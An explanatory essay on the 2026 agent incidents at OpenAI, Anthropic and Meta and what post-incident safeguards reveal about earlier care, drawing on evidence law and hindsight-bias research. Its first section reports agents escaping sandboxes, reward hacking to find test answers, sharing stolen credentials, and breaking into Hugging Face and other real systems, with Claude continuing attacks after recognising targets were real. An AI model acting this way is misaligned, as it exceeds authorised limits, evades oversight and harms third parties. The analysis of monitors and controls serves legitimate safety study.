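# After an AI agent incident: what new safeguards show about earlier care, and how outsiders could check

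## The 2026 agent incidents and the safeguards added afterwards

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that acts through tools. It can run commands on a computer, write and execute programs, and open web pages, choosing each step based on the result of the last, whereas a simple chatbot just returns text. An *agent incident* is an event in which an agent does something that its developer did not authorise and that harms or could harm others. Several came to light in the summer of 2026. On 21 July the American developer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 30 July its competitor Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In all of these cases the agents were taking tests of their hacking ability.

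Both companies announced new safeguards within weeks. Some were new, while others were tools that the companies already ran on their products or in other parts of their research but had not applied to the tests in question. Lawyers, psychologists and accident investigators have all studied inferences such as "a company that could add a protection in August should have had it in June", and they have found reasons to be careful with them.

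### How developers test for dangerous abilities

A *capability evaluation* is a test of what a model can do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to help decide which protections it will need. One common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The examiner hides a piece of secret information, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional network and tells the model to break in and fetch it by any method it can find. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluations to February 2025, when the company gave one of its models 40 of these challenges.

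The model takes the test inside a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its sandboxes are virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI cuts off their internet access for some tasks.

A sandbox is one layer of a developer's *safety stack*, meaning all the protections around a model. In another layer, training, the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and stay within its task. Blocking filters, which developers call classifiers, are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and stop dangerous material. Monitoring checks what the model does for signs of trouble. In *chain-of-thought monitoring*, an automated reviewer reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. When monitoring raises an alert, someone must respond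 and have the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) groups the company's safeguards into monitoring, alignment (making the model behave as its developer intends) and security.

*Production safeguards* are the protections a developer applies to the models it offers to customers. Developers deliberately remove some of them for capability evaluations, because a model that refuses to attack, or whose attack a filter blocks, gets a low score whatever its real ability. A developer who trusted that score would underestimate what the model could do for someone who got round the filter. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, also switches off the developers' filters. Its *Incident Report* explains that it does this, and allows access to the open internet, to match the conditions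 of a capable human attacker.

Developers differ in how many safeguards they remove for testing. OpenAI ran its July tests without classifiers, with a weakened tendency to refuse, and without the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that its customers get. Anthropic removed its classifiers and its usual monitoring for misuse, but kept the models' safety training. The argument from measurement applies to protections that change what the model does, but not to the sandbox or to a monitor that only reads the record and alerts a person. Anthropic itself says that testing without the usual safeguards is safe only if the developer has contained the test.

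### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 8 to 21 July

ExploitGym, the test at the centre of the OpenAI incident, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, two models were involved. A research prototype took most of the actions in the incident. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers with production safeguards.

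The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could install software from a package service that OpenAI hosted internally. On 8 July agents exploited a flaw in this service to reach the public internet. Agents that should have been working alone also used the service to leave one another notes, tools and login details. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had by then missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

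The agents were looking for answers to the test. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a score by a route the designers did not intend. Agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions, and on 10 July one of them found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The hardest tasks seem to have driven much of this. About 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

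Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its dataset-processing workers, obtained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Along the way, they used an account at another online service, which OpenAI has not named, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

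Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it out and disclosed it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company had worked out that an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model powered the agents. It had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and it had reported the incident to law enforcement.

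OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's security staff to unusual activity in the company's research network. Agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster there later that day. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its response to the breach. The two companies had been investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July.

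The alert came eleven days after the agents left the sandbox. According to OpenAI, the agents' activity against the company's own infrastructure triggered it, and that activity was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI's detailed timeline contains no alert from the three days of the breach.

OpenAI explained the missing safeguards more fully over time. In its first disclosure, it described the test environment as highly isolated and said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off. On 26 August it added that it had already been running chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research organisations, published their own investigation the same day. The fixes differ because there were three different failures. OpenAI chose to leave the deployment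 safeguards off, had not extended the chain-of-thought monitors to this work, and used a sandbox that failed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in all and found six in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

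All six runs used an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps to run such tests. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking out of a sandbox.

In the incident that Anthropic judged in July to have had the most serious impact, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, extracted credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In every run it recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.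 The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to go further into its infrastructure. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped after it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic traced the earliest of these events to April. By 30 July it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

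Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident in an assessment of its models' behaviour, bringing the total to seven runs. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems during another test by the same evaluator. The July review had relied on an AI-driven search to find the relevant transcripts, and the search had missed a set of them, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no further case of similar or worse severity. The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and a review of more than 141,000 runs had missed it, which is a reason to treat any developer's first count as provisional.

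Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it had called the events closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing that the systems it met were simulated. In the later assessment, the company concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the new diagnosis is right, closing the open connection prevents a repeat of these particular events but does not change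 the model's tendency to reason and act this way.

More cases followed in early August. AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test that deliberately allowed internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company after its testing partner, again Irregular, mistakenly gave the model internet access (Reuters, 2026). Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also exploited a live website during a test at Irregular, separate from the test that led to the Hugging Face incident. Models from three competing developers had thus reached real systems from a single supplier's test environments.

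### What the companies changed

A *later fix* is any protection that a developer adds or changes after an incident. Fixes differ in what they can reveal about the period before the incident. Some are new inventions, which the developer did not have in usable form when the incident happened. Others extend an existing tool to a *coverage gap*, the place where things went wrong and the developer had not applied the tool. Others correct something that was faulty by the developer's own standards, such as a connection that should have been closed or unclear rules about who may stop a test.

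Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sorted its measures in this way. OpenAI set out its plans in the two August posts and the technical report, and Anthropic set out its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta promised a full retrospective when it confirmed its case, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's main measures divide as follows.

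| Kind of fix | Company | Measure | State at the end of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| New invention | OpenAI | Multistage monitor: detectors inside the model pass suspicious activity to automated investigators | In use |
| New invention | OpenAI | Company-wide tool for halting evaluations by task, agent or workload | In development |
| New invention | OpenAI | Training that teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions | In development |
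| New invention | Anthropic | Real-time classifier that blocks attempts to probe or escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person | In use for internal cyber evaluations; modified version in use in training |
| Existing tool, coverage gap | OpenAI | Chain-of-thought monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Required |
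| Existing tool, coverage gap | OpenAI | Virtual-machine sandboxes for high-risk code, with two independent layers of network isolation | Required; work continuing |
| Existing tool, coverage gap | OpenAI | Core alignment techniques at more stages of training | Under way |
| Existing tool, coverage gap | Anthropic | After-the-fact monitoring of most other internal use of agents | In use |
| Existing tool, coverage gap | Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | Done |
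| Existing tool, coverage gap | Anthropic | Continuous monitoring of tests at outside evaluators | Condition for partners |
| Corrected mistake | OpenAI | Removal of the shared package service from the affected research environment; fewer outbound connections | Service removed; other restrictions continuing |
| Corrected mistake | OpenAI | Clearer rules on when to escalate misbehaviour and who may stop a run | In development |
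| Corrected mistake | Anthropic | Check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | In use; condition for partners |
| Corrected mistake | Anthropic | Prompts that state the limits of the exercise as instructions | In use; condition for partners |
| Corrected mistake | Anthropic | Check that each task has a solution | In use; condition for partners |

Several of these placements are debatable. Anthropic's real-time classifier is new as a working system, but the company already shipped classifiers with its products and monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, so a critic could fairly move it down the table. OpenAI's monitoring appears twice because the company both rebuilt the monitor and extended monitoring to work that the old one had not covered. The isolation measures fit the middle group less well than the monitoring does. Virtual machines are an old technology, but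 both companies describe stronger isolation than they had before, which goes beyond using the same tool in a new place.

The package service is the hardest case to classify, but it belongs among the mistakes because its design was at fault. The service had internet access and many workloads shared it, so a flaw in one program was enough to open a way out. OpenAI later corrected this design as well as the software flaws. The argument for calling the escape bad luck is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in a supplier's software, and that OpenAI had introduced the service partly as a protection, so that agents would fetch software from an internal copy instead of contacting public sites directly.

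Anthropic is more direct about its own gaps, admitting that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also writes that the company-wide security drive it had begun in April missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

OpenAI's technical report lists several measures under "Changes made" that the company was still developing, including the tool for halting evaluations and the new escalation rules. Extending an existing tool can also take substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power used by the monitored work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments and widened the monitoring. Anthropic held back higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some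 were still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

### Two separate questions

One question raised by these fixes is whether the companies took *reasonable care* before the incidents. Reasonable care means the precautions that a careful developer would have taken with the knowledge then available, and failing to take them is negligence. The answer depends on what OpenAI's staff knew, or should have known, before 8 July, and what Anthropic's staff knew, or should have known, before its first known incident in January. It also depends on which protections each company could have used at the time, what they would have cost, and whether they would have spoiled the measurement.

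The other question is whether the protections are *adequate*, meaning that they keep the risk of further incidents, including ones unlike those of July, acceptably low. Both companies say that safeguards they already had would have caught much of what happened. Even if they are right, the next model may be more capable and may fail in a different way.

The answers can differ. A developer may have done everything a careful firm would have done in June and still have defences too weak for the model it trains in September. Another may have carelessly left a connection open but since have built protections that would satisfy any critic.

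## What a later fix shows about earlier care

People who infer from a later fix that a lab was careless usually reason that the lab added a protection after the incident and could have added the same one before it.

Someone who adds a safeguard after an accident may not have been careless before it, even if the safeguard was already available. Harvard's *The Exploding Pinto*, a text for students of evidence law, describes a homeowner who puts up a barrier after a chunk of ice slides off the roof and hits a pedestrian. Suppose any hardware shop sold such barriers the winter before. Whether the homeowner was careless that winter still depends on other facts, such as whether ice had ever slid off the roof and what a barrier would have cost.

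The argument therefore needs three more premises. The first is that a careful lab could have foreseen this kind of harm from what people knew at the time. The second is that the protection was feasible for the work in question, not just available somewhere. OpenAI and Anthropic both had classifiers in June, but a classifier that blocks attacks would have spoiled a test of attacking ability. The third is that, on the information then available, the protection would have reduced risk enough to justify its burden, because courts weigh those two things when they judge negligence. A lab can always think of more protections than it can run, and it learns which one it needed only afterwards.

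OpenAI, for example, already used chain-of-thought monitoring elsewhere before the incident and now requires it for evaluations like those of July. These facts establish both premises of the original argument and largely show that the monitoring was feasible. They don't show whether OpenAI's staff had reason to expect a breakout from that test, or whether monitoring it was worth the cost. The company's published cost estimate is for its new, more elaborate monitoring, so it is a poor guide to the cost of extending the old kind. Evidence on both questions has to come from before 8 July.

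In Anthropic's tests, by contrast, the internet connection was open even though Anthropic meant the environment to be sealed. Anthropic had therefore already accepted that isolation was feasible and worthwhile. The remaining dispute is whether it took reasonable steps to confirm that the connection was closed.

### Hart and Rule 407

In *Hart v Lancashire and Yorkshire Rly Co* (1869), English judges first rejected the inference that a repair made after an accident shows earlier fault. Baron Bramwell, one of the judges, held that people do not give evidence against themselves "simply by adopting a new plan" to prevent another accident, and called the opposite view "barbarous". He also rejected the idea that because the world "gets wiser as it gets older", it must have been foolish before. Nearly every American state came to accept the doctrine, and in 1975 Congress enacted it for the federal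 courts as Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

The rule, which Justia's *Rule 407* reproduces with its drafters' notes, bars a party from using evidence of "subsequent remedial measures" to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. These are later measures that would have made the earlier injury or harm less likely. The drafting committee meant the rule to cover repairs, safety devices, changes in company rules and the dismissal of employees. An evidence treatise, vLex's *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, adds disciplinary action, new warnings and redesigned products. Most of what OpenAI and Anthropic had put in place by the end of August 2026 would fit that definition, including the new monitors and the instructions in Anthropic's test prompts.

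The committee gave two grounds for the rule. The first is Bramwell's point that a repair is just as consistent with accident, or with carelessness by the injured person, as with fault by the defendant. But the committee conceded that this ground alone would not justify excluding the evidence, because a repair can still be some evidence of fault, and American courts generally admit anything that makes a disputed fact more or less probable. The second ground, which the committee called "more impressive", is that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. The rule therefore rests mainly on a theory about how defendants behave.

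A court may therefore admit a later fix to prove something other than fault, such as that the defendant owned or controlled the dangerous thing or that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes the point. It may also admit a fix to discredit a witness's testimony (impeachment). The drafters cite *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), where a redesigned alternator shaft was evidence that the manufacturer could have built a safer one before a plane crashed. In *Powers v. J. B. Michael & Co.* (1964), a road contractor put up warning signs after an accident, and the court let the plaintiff use them to show that the contractor controlled that stretch of road.

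If someone harmed in the July breach sued OpenAI, and the company argued that nobody could have monitored those evaluations, the plaintiff could show the jury that OpenAI monitors them now. If OpenAI conceded that monitoring had been feasible, the plaintiff would lose that reason for mentioning the fix. The exception thus admits a fix as evidence of feasibility, the premise it best supports, but the general rule still forbids using the fix to infer negligence.

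Congress amended the rule in 1997 to make clear that it covers only changes made after the event that caused the harm. It therefore doesn't cover the monitors that OpenAI was already running elsewhere in June, which are the more useful half of the coverage gap for a critic. Harvard's *Locking the Barn Door*, another text for law students, shows how the same measure can come after one event and before another. A construction company's crane hits a pedestrian, and the next day the superintendent orders crews to post a lookout whenever they work within ten feet of a pavement. The day after that, the crane hits someone else in the same place. The order is a later fix in the first pedestrian's case, but in the second pedestrian's case it is a precaution that the company already knew it needed. Likewise, the protections that labs announced in August 2026 would be earlier measures in a lawsuit over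 an incident in October.

Courts disagree about whether a fix must respond to the injury in question for the rule to exclude it from evidence. McQuillan (2023), in *Limiting Limited Liability*, compares two medical product cases. In *Chlopek v. Federal Insurance Co.* (2007), a patient suffered permanent tissue damage after wearing a cooling device continuously, and the manufacturer later added a warning against using it for more than twelve hours a day. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit excluded the new label and held that the manufacturer's motive for changing it was irrelevant. In *In re Davol* (2021), a case about hernia mesh, a trial judge in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. The judge reasoned that the rule could otherwise cover a step taken ten years later for some other purpose. McQuillan favours the second approach.

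A lab's reasons for adding safeguards also matter. It may add them because its next model will be more capable, and safeguards added for that reason are weak evidence about how careful it was with the last one.

### Investigation reports

After an incident, a company usually writes a report as well as making repairs, and the report may reveal more about earlier care than the repairs do. Most American courts that have considered the question treat reports and repairs differently. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held in *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006) that Rule 407 does not exclude an investigation or its report, because an investigation makes an accident less likely only through the changes that follow it. Applying this holding, the trial court in *Ponds et al v. Force Corporation* found that the rule did not bar most of a company's "Root Cause Investigation Report".

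The law firm Goldberg Segalla (2021) lists several other decisions on the same side. In one, *Ensign v. Marion County* (1996), an Oregon court reasoned that the rule covers only measures that someone could have taken before the event. By that reasoning, the rule would not cover an investigation of the event, which can only happen afterward.

Massachusetts courts take the opposite view. Following a 1988 case against the Boston transit authority, they have extended the exclusion to the results of a defendant's investigation into the causes of an accident, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026). This is understandable, since a company that expects a jury to read its frank diagnosis may decide not to write one. But the jury then loses what is often the best account of what the company knew.

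OpenAI's technical report of 26 August contains both kinds of material, a detailed timeline and a list headed "Changes made". A court that followed the Fifth Circuit would probably let a jury see the timeline but exclude the completed changes. By the same reasoning, the items still in development might not count as measures, because a plan reduces no risk until someone implements it. A Massachusetts court might refuse to admit any of the document as proof of negligence. Legal privilege, a separate doctrine, could still protect internal drafts and advice in either court.

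### Readers outside the courtroom

Rule 407 governs what a party may prove in a federal trial, and most states have similar rules. Rule 407 does not bind a regulator deciding whether to open an inquiry, a journalist writing about an incident or a customer choosing between labs. A regulator who later sued a lab in federal court would have to follow it.

These readers are free to consider evidence that a judge would withhold from a jury, but Bramwell's point about logic still applies to them because it concerns what a repair can prove. The statute in New South Wales, Australia, is a better model for them than an outright ban. The *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002* provides that later action that would have avoided the harm if taken earlier "does not of itself" create liability or amount to an admission. The same section provides that a defendant is not liable merely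 because it could have avoided the risk by doing something differently. The two provisions address both premises of the simple argument, and the words "of itself" allow a plaintiff to supply the missing premises.

### Whether admitting fixes deters repairs

The policy behind Rule 407 depends on the factual claim that some defendants would leave hazards in place if juries could hear about repairs. Fielding (2009), in *Rhode Island's 407 Subsequent Remedial Measure Exception*, looked for empirical support and found none. Fielding quotes the legal scholar Victor Schwartz, who found in 1971 that no court or writer had produced data showing that the exclusion had caused a single repair.

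Several states have gone without the rule that keeps later fixes out of evidence. Kansas courts admitted them for about eighty years, until 1963, and according to Schwartz no defendant in that time produced evidence that the practice discouraged repairs. Maine admitted them from 1976 to 1995, when political opposition led to a repeal, and Rhode Island has admitted them since 1987 despite strenuous objections from defence lawyers and insurers. This record is limited evidence that admitting fixes doesn't discourage repairs. None of these sources describes a comparison of repair rates between states or before and after a change of rule, and a defendant has little reason to testify that it left a hazard alone to protect its legal position.

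Critics also argue that it would be irrational to forgo a repair to avoid creating evidence. Charles Wright and Kenneth Graham, in a treatise quoted by Fielding, write that many defendants have never heard of the rule, and that those who have would know how many exceptions it has. A lawyer would advise the owner of a dangerous thing to repair it, because the first accident has put the owner on notice and a second would be much harder to defend. Failure to repair can also become evidence of gross negligence. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California thought it "manifestly unrealistic" that a mass producer would forgo an improvement and risk innumerable further lawsuits just to keep that improvement out of one trial.

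These arguments are more persuasive for large manufacturers than for the homeowner with the icy roof. *The Exploding Pinto* notes that the critics have no more data than the rule's supporters. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules considered amending the rule in November 2021 and decided against it.

Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes two experiments, designed with Kylie Santos, on the related question of whether evidence of a fix hurts the defendant. More than 1,700 mock jurors watched a short video of a trial and gave a verdict. In one experiment, a tenant had fallen down a steep staircase that the landlord later rebuilt with a landing. In the other, a snowboarder had been injured on a board that the manufacturer later redesigned. Only some jurors heard about the later change.

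Hearing about the later fix made jurors more likely to find the defendant liable in both experiments. In the snowboard case, however, average damages fell from $310,000 to $259,000, and the share of jurors who thought the plaintiff partly to blame rose from 31 to 46 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant alone (p = 0.076 and 0.11), but the combined drop in what the plaintiff would have received was (p = 0.04). Chao suggests that a defendant who fixes the problem looks less blameworthy. The staircase case showed no such effect, so the finding on damages needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Defendants have some reason to fear that evidence of a fix will make them more likely to be found liable, but no one has tested whether that fear ever stops them from making repairs.

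AI developers resemble the manufacturer in *Ault* more than the homeowner. They repeatedly run the same kinds of test with increasingly capable models, so a lab that leaves a weakness unfixed risks another incident, this time with proof that it knew about the weakness. Criticism of their fixes is unlikely to stop developers from making repairs, but it could plausibly affect how much they publish about them.

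### How far a fix should move an estimate

If a fix is weak evidence of carelessness, it helps to know how weak. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, explains the standard tool, Bayes's rule, which prescribes how a rational person revises a probability on receiving new evidence. The calculation uses odds, so a probability of 25 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 3. One multiplies the odds held before the evidence by the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. For a later fix:

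odds of carelessness after learning of the fix = odds before × (share of careless labs that make the fix ÷ share of careful labs that make it)

Wittlin gives the example of a juror in a murder trial who starts with a 25 per cent probability that the defendant is guilty, then hears testimony that is six times as likely if the defendant is guilty. The odds of guilt rise from 1:3 to 6:3, a probability of two thirds. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the defendant is guilty has a ratio of one and leaves the odds unchanged.

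Wittlin also points out that a later fix may indicate either that the defendant knew all along that the precaution was necessary or that it revised its estimate of the risk because of the accident. Prior knowledge suggests carelessness, but a careful person revises an estimate after an accident. Since careful and careless labs both have reason to make changes after an agent incident, a fix alone should have a ratio close to one.

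The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic, and nobody has measured the real shares. The starting probabilities are those of someone who already knows the incident happened.

| What the observer learns | Careless labs | Careful labs | Likelihood ratio | Result from a 50% start | Result from a 25% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab made some fix | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% | 28% |
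| The lab needed a particular fix that careful labs seldom need | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% | 50% |

In the first row, an observer who starts with even odds that the lab was careless shifts that estimate by only four percentage points. The estimate could move in either direction, because careless labs may also be careless about repairs. If 95 per cent of careful labs and only 80 per cent of careless ones made a fix, learning of it would lower the probability of carelessness from 50 to 46 per cent. Critics of Rule 407 similarly argue that a defendant who changes nothing after an accident looks worse than one who makes changes.

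A long list of fixes does not solve this problem. Applying the first ratio once for each of five fixes would raise the probability from 50 to 70 per cent, but this is valid only if each fix is independent evidence. Measures that a lab adopts together after one incident, often through a single decision to tighten security, are far from independent. A lab that publishes fifteen changes may simply have reviewed its systems more thoroughly than one that publishes three.

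The second row differs because its evidence concerns what was missing before the incident. The result depends heavily on how many careful labs would have had the same gap. If 45 per cent of them would have had it, instead of 20, the probability would rise from 50 to only 57 per cent. If 5 per cent would have, it would rise to 92 per cent. The kind of fix is therefore far more informative about earlier care than the fact that a lab made one.

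OpenAI's multistage monitor, introduced in August, is weak evidence about earlier care because it is a new invention that a careful lab might well have lacked in June. The strength of the evidence from a coverage gap depends on the reason for the gap. Careful labs would often have left blocking filters off a capability evaluation, but fewer would have had a reason to leave out a monitor that does not affect the score. Corrected mistakes, such as Anthropic's new check that a sandbox is sealed before each test, are stronger evidence still if most careful labs were already making the check. That would have to be shown separately, because the open connections in both Anthropic's and Meta's tests with Irregular could mean either that careful labs normally relied on a supplier's word or that carelessness was common in the field.

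## How knowing the outcome distorts judgments of care

The likelihood ratios for later fixes depend on estimates of how a careful lab would have behaved, and the people who make those estimates usually know the outcome. That knowledge can distort their judgment in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result gives no new information about the risk.

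Suppose a lab estimates, on good evidence, that an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping from a test. It runs the test and the agent escapes. A reviewer with hindsight bias concludes that the chance must have looked more like 1 in 20 beforehand, and so thinks the escape was more foreseeable than it was. A reviewer with outcome bias accepts the 1 in 1,000 estimate but still judges the lab more harshly than one that took the same risk without an escape. The same reviewer can have both biases.

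### Experiments on hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the founding experiments. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and assigned probabilities to four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence stating which outcome had happened, but each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four received false information. Roughly 370 students at two Israeli universities took part.

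In one version, students who read only the passage gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent, while students who also read that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Reporting an outcome raised the probability readers gave it in all 24 such comparisons across the events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds they gave it about doubled, and the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed improbable.

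Fischhoff acknowledges that people can legitimately learn something from an outcome about how likely it was. Two further experiments therefore asked students for judgments that the outcome should not affect. In one, 80 students read an outcome and then tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated its likelihood 9.2 points higher than students who did not know it. In the other, 94 students predicted the answers of people who had not known the outcome. Those who had read an outcome predicted likelihoods for it 8.7 points higher than those who had not. A reviewer of an agent incident has a similar task, judging what other people could have foreseen.

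The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers became cautious only after sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.8, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 among those who did not know the outcome.

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 results from 95 studies and found an average *d* of 0.39. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person who knows the outcome will rate it as more probable than a random person who doesn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. *The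 hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which converts to a *d* of about 0.35. The bias is therefore modest on average, and the 2004 paper found it to be smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found an average *d* of 0.60 among 890 participants. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a *d* of only 0.12 across all its comparisons pooled together. One failed replication does not overturn the many other studies that have found the bias, but its strength may vary between settings.

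### Judging negligence after a flood

A modest shift in probability can still change many verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to judge a precaution against flooding. In the scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay a drawbridge operator through the winter, when the river normally froze and no boats needed to pass. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris began to dam the river. Employing the operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so they told participants to favour the precaution only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent.

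One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing held before any flood, and 6 of its 25 members (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. Another group heard essentially the same testimony as a trial, after the city had declined to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of its 26 members, 15 (58 per cent) held the city liable. Most of the second group therefore found the city negligent for a choice that three quarters of the first group had made. Many of the probability estimates were close to the threshold (14 people chose 5 per cent and 11 chose 15), so a small change of opinion was enough to reverse a decision.

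A third group heard the trial with a warning about hindsight and gave nearly the same verdicts as the group that heard it without one. With the two trial groups combined, the gap between foresight and hindsight is 33 percentage points, but the experiment was small and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 11 to 54. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not, and that their participants decided alone rather than deliberating as a jury would.

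Professional judges show the bias too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 experiment in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave 84 German judges a criminal case with or without its outcome. Judges who knew the outcome considered the harm more foreseeable and found negligence more often. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested 167 US federal magistrate judges for *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001) and found that hindsight bias significantly affected their decisions.

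The German judges showed no significant bias when asked whether some harm was foreseeable, rather than the particular harm in the case. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suspect that the general question was too vague and that the two groups understood it differently. Reviewers of agent incidents should still answer the general and specific questions separately. For OpenAI, the general question is whether it could have foreseen that an agent would reach an outside system, and the specific one is whether it could have foreseen that agents would escape through a package service and break into Hugging Face.

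### The same decision with a different result

To isolate outcome bias, an experimenter has to give participants the probabilities, so that learning the result doesn't change their estimate of the risk. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, did this by asking 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions. In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

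Each student judged both versions of the cases, which were spaced apart in the questionnaire. Students rated the decision with the good result higher in 44 per cent of the pairs, rated the one with the bad result higher in 9 per cent, and rated both the same in the rest. The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

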